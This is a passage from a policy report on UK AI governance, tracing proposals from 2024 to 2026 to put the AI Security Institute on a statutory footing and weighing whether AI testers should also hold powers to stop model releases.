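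Such a power would not have settled the dispute with the White House. American companies would have had to choose between a British legal demand and a request from their own government. If the Act allowed it, the British government could have fined a company that refused its demand, but this might have damaged relations with the United States. Companies might also have delayed releasing their models in the UK.

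The Institute's form would have mattered more once somebody had to decide whether to use the power. A minister could have held back to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or because the government wanted the companies' help with its Biosecurity Lab. An independent body would have had less reason to consider either. If it had used the power, safety testing might have benefited, but ministers would have had to deal with a diplomatic dispute they had not chosen.

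Because the Institute is a directorate, Burnham could move it within days of taking office. This also helps explain why its directors could write to him directly. Being a directorate also means that its staff need special arrangements on hiring, nationality and pay. The Institute has coped fairly well with the staffing rules so far, but each arrangement depends on the agreement of the Civil Service Commission, the Treasury or a minister.

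One of the four principles Burnham presented to the Liaison Committee was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, perhaps by working inside their laboratories. The Institute could send staff to any developer that agreed, but putting them inside a company that refused would need an Act of Parliament, whatever form the Institute took.

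## Proposals to put the Institute or a new regulator into law, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Labour ministers promised to make AI companies submit their most advanced models for testing, and to turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. They had done neither by early December 2026. Two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws that autumn, and one of them also wanted a new regulator. Ministers say they will legislate where necessary but have not promised a bill on AI safety.

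### What Labour promised in 2024

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the idea in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation, but did not list an AI bill, according to *UK’s new government makes moves on AI safety*, by the law firm Linklaters. Neither the manifesto nor the speech specified what would happen to the Institute.

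Peter Kyle, then science secretary, gave more detail to a House of Lords committee on 5 November. He said he would introduce legislation to create "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing" and to make the Institute "into an arm's-length body to give it a bit of independence", according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).

The compulsion was in effect a power to access models. Lord Strasburger, a member of the committee, then asked whether the Institute would have the power to step in if it found something unsafe in a model. Kyle replied that the government took the dangers seriously and that he was "swiftly" putting the Institute on a statutory footing, but he did not say that anyone would be able to stop a release.

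The next day Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the change would give the Institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to part of the newspaper's report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Linklaters understood him to mean he would introduce the legislation in 2025. The Financial Times also described the legislation as a bill for the current parliament, which could last until 2029.

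Another minister told the Lords on 21 November that the legislation would strengthen the Institute by "putting it on a statutory footing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The minister did not mention an arm's-length body in that passage.

Kyle's firmest statement came on 3 December, when he told MPs he wanted an organisation that "will not get drawn into the rough and tumble of politics" and said no minister should be able to play games with it, "including me". Its long-term objectives would be "set in statute", according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024).

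He also reassured companies that he was "merely" making their existing voluntary commitments binding, which understated the change. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. If Parliament made that promise binding, someone would have to decide when a company had broken it.

Kyle never said which class of arm's-length body he had in mind. An executive agency would have met the literal wording of his promise, but would not have protected the Institute from ministers. Objectives set in law and a long-term future suggest an executive non-departmental public body (NDPB). A non-ministerial department could also have had both, but official guidance discourages creating new ones.

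Kyle told MPs that no minister should play games with the Institute. Two months later he renamed it and changed its priorities, which he could do because it was still a directorate.

### How the plan faded

The government soon described a weaker plan in its response to a Commons committee's report on AI governance. It said it would put the Institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers (*UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Such an Act could have given the Institute a permanent remit while leaving companies free to refuse testing.

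The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June it reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Kyle moved to the business department that September.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had meanwhile reintroduced his own bill, which would have required ministers to create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The bill did not specify what class of public body the Authority would be. Bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support.

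Ministers increasingly answered questions about the Institute by talking about existing regulators. Feryal Clark did so in July 2025, saying that these regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, the medicines regulator checks an AI tool that diagnoses cancer, and the financial regulator checks one that approves loans. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that is not yet in use, because no single regulator is responsible for it.

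In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, referred in his reply to regulation at the point of use and described the Institute's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions, according to Hansard. He told a parliamentary committee the same year that public sector expertise, "not least through the AI Security Institute", was one of the building blocks of trust in AI, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. He did not mention changing the Institute's legal form in either answer.

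Some peers were losing patience. In a debate on 4 June 2026, one quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society and had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*).

In September 2026 The Guardian reported that the government's work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) said the government was examining how "existing institutions" and rules needed to respond, and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention a bill, a new body or Kyle's promise. He also denied writing to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before.

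In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, Narayan said in his speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary", which leaves ministers to judge when legislation is necessary.

### The human rights committee's regulator

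The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee of MPs and peers began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

It focused mainly on AI that people already use. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Several regulators deal with some of these harms, but the committee found that no single body coordinates them, so some victims have nowhere to go for redress.

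The committee also criticised technology companies for passing legal liability to their customers. An employer that buys a system to monitor its staff may not understand how it works, but can still be responsible for the harm it does. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer. This directly challenges regulation at the point of use, where regulators mostly deal with the customer.

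The committee wanted the law to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to their risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damage human rights. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain.

The Institute could not easily become this regulator. It tests the most advanced models for security risks, and since 2025 it has not focused on bias, which is central to the committee's report. It would need lawyers and investigators who understand equality and data protection law, and ministers would have to reverse Kyle's decision about its priorities.

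The committee's summary does not name a class of body, but its examples include prisons. These are part of government, so the regulator would sometimes have to investigate ministers' own departments. A directorate or an executive agency would be badly placed to do that because ministers legally control both. The proposal therefore implies an executive NDPB or, if the regulator were large, a non-ministerial department.

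### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee, formerly the Business and Trade Committee, took its first evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Institute and senior officials gave evidence last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

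The committee agreed a report four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, two were Conservatives and two were Liberal Democrats.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the Institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". The report warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that testers will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

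The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, which the table groups by the kind of work needed to fill them. The grouping and the last column are this report's inferences, not the committee's.

| Work needed | Gaps the committee identified | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Parliament and ministers |
| Testing | No legal power to access models; no independent verification of companies' safety claims | The Institute or another testing body |
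| Enforcing rules | Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models; no required safety evidence before release; no compulsory incident reporting; no power to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | A regulator, or a minister with officials |
| Protecting individuals | Inadequate liability and redress; weak protection for whistleblowers | Mainly courts and tribunals |

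Half of the gaps concern enforcement, which the Institute does not do. Giving it the power to access models would fill one gap and help with another.

#### How far the committee separates testing from stopping

In its summary, the committee treats the lack of access powers and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate problems. It also says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that research institutions should inform those decisions.

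The committee therefore distinguishes between supplying evidence and deciding what to do about it, and it describes the Institute as a centre of expertise in testing and research. This distinction does not require two organisations, because a minister could hold the power to stop a release and act on the Institute's advice, even if the Institute remained in the minister's department. The summary does not say who should hold that power.

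Any power to stop the release of a model would also have limits. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An order to withdraw such a model achieves little once people have copies, so the power would have to apply before the release.

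#### A duty to prevent harm

The committee said that filling the gaps with specific rules would not be enough. It suggested that the UK might also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The duty to prevent harm would have the largest effect on the choice of public body. Under workplace safety law, employers have a general duty to protect people, and the Health and Safety Executive, an NDPB, investigates and can prosecute those that fail. A similar duty on AI developers would need an enforcer with technical staff, and companies would want to know in advance what the enforcer expected of them.

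### Should the testers be able to stop a release?

Kyle wanted to keep the Institute out of regulation. When Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked him in December 2024 how it would work with other bodies, he said it needed independence to focus "entirely" on safety before release, and that existing regulators would take over after that. He also praised its commercially sensitive relationships with AI companies.

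The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute an "independent, technical and non-regulatory arm's-length body". The new body would improve the science of testing AI and promote international standards for safety tools.

One reason for this separation is that a company would be more careful about giving testers special access to a model if those testers could also block its release. Its lawyers might check every message, and its researchers might stop mentioning problems they had only begun to suspect. Under the voluntary approach, the Institute has found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

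Separation could also help testers be candid. A regulator that stops a release must be ready to defend its evidence in court, so it may keep quiet about uncertain findings. The Institute's directors could give the Prime Minister a serious warning in November while telling him that they were highly uncertain.

A tester with the power to approve models would have a reputation to protect. If it approved a model that criminals later used in a major cyber-attack, its staff would be investigating their own decision. Britain's railways avoid this problem by having the Rail Accident Investigation Branch find out why accidents happen, while a separate regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, enforces safety law. The 2003 Act that set up the branch prevents it from deciding who was to blame.

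Making the Institute a regulator could also make it harder to recruit researchers. People who join to study new models might not want to spend their time on legal notices and appeals. A regulator might need stricter rules on staff leaving for the companies it oversees, which could put off people who expect to return to industry.

The argument for combining testing and regulation in one body starts with the shortage of experts. A separate regulator would need people who could understand the Institute's reports and challenge a developer's reply, and it would probably try to hire many of them from the Institute. If it had too few, it would either accept the Institute's findings without question or repeat its work.

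A combined body could also decide sooner, because it could start preparing its decision while tests were still running. A developer might finish a model only a few weeks before it plans to release it. If testers found a serious danger, a separate regulator might have only a few days to study the evidence, hear from the company and make a decision. With a combined body, developers would also have to show their unreleased models to only one organisation, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

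Gardner put a related problem to Kyle. In healthcare, the medicines regulator oversees the development of medical devices and another regulator oversees the services that use them. She said that "little glitches and gaps" can appear when one hands over to the other. A handover between AI testers and a regulator could have the same weakness, though Gardner was not arguing for a combined AI body.

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about the most extreme risks from AI, wants a licensing system in which only developers that meet safety requirements can proceed with their work. This comes close to combining licensing and testing in one body, because the licensing body would need to test models or have someone else test them. The medicines regulator does both, licensing medicines and testing batches of vaccines in its laboratories before doctors can use them.

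In his October speech, Narayan gave another example that supports combining them, although he did not use it that way. He said early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors. The inspectors could enter factories and enforce the rules. The Institute has neither power over an AI company that refuses to cooperate.

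According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that people at the leading AI developers were worried about the pace of progress and thought governments needed to act. But ministers cannot tell from a company's support for intervention whether it would prefer one public body or two.

The trust argument has become weaker since September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the Institute test it first, even though the Institute had no power to block the model. However, the episode is better evidence for giving testers a legal right of access than for letting them stop a release.

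Parliament could give AI testers access powers like those of the rail accident investigators, and leave a minister or regulator to decide what to do about their findings. Companies would still be cautious, because testers would have to pass on evidence of a serious danger, but a company could no longer avoid this by refusing the test.

A combined body could also separate testing from decision-making internally. It could use a panel like the Competition and Markets Authority's to decide whether to stop a release, so that the people who tested a model did not also judge the case. The body would have a single pool of experts, but developers might not see much difference between its testers and its decision-makers.

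### The Prime Minister's four principles

Burnham set out four principles when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026:

- people must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks;
- AI should be a force for good, with powerful models kept away from people who would misuse them.

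He called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. G20 leaders' agreements are not normally legally binding, so the compact would not by itself give the Institute access to AI models.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the report by Byrne's committee. Those on incidents and independent checks closely match two of the committee's ten gaps. But Burnham's principles do not include a legal right to test models, and the first principle does not specify who would intervene or what they could do to a company that objected.

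No. 10's announcement promised only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to improve their defences, and bring data centres under the same rules. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill could limit the damage from AI-enabled attacks, but it is not a substitute for testing models before release.

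Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The committee is a group of ministers who meet to agree policy, not a public body with its own staff and legal powers. It could settle disagreements between departments about an AI bill, but No. 10 did not say that the committee would consider one.

The announcement therefore committed the government to neither an AI safety bill nor a new public body.

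### The type of body each proposal implies

Kyle and the Tony Blair Institute both asked for an "arm's-length body" but did not say which of the three classes it should be. The entries in the last column of the table are all inferences about which form best fits each proposal.

| Proposal | Main request | Form it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle, 2024 | Compulsory testing, and an Institute protected from ministers | Executive NDPB |
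| Tony Blair Institute | An independent technical body that does not regulate | Executive NDPB |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new regulator with strong sanctions | Executive NDPB or non-ministerial department |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Powers over access and deployment, with government deciding acceptable risk | Directorate using a minister's powers, or a separate regulator |
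| ControlAI | Licences for AI developers | Executive NDPB, or executive agency if ministers kept control |
| Burnham, November 2026 | International principles and voluntary evaluation | Directorate, as now |

Kyle's plan and the Tony Blair Institute's both imply a non-departmental public body (NDPB), but Kyle also wanted to force companies to submit models for testing. An NDPB that tested models only with companies' agreement might not need its own Act if ministers set it up as a company.

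An executive agency could run the licensing system that ControlAI proposes, as one already does for medicines. But only a few companies would need an AI licence, so a minister with legal control over licensing would face heavy lobbying each time one of them applied.

The business committee's proposals could lead to the smallest reorganisation or one of the largest. An Act could give a Secretary of State powers to access and stop models while leaving the Institute's staff where they are. Parliament could instead create a regulator to enforce the full range of rules the committee wants, with the Institute inside it or alongside it. The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its response is due in January 2027.
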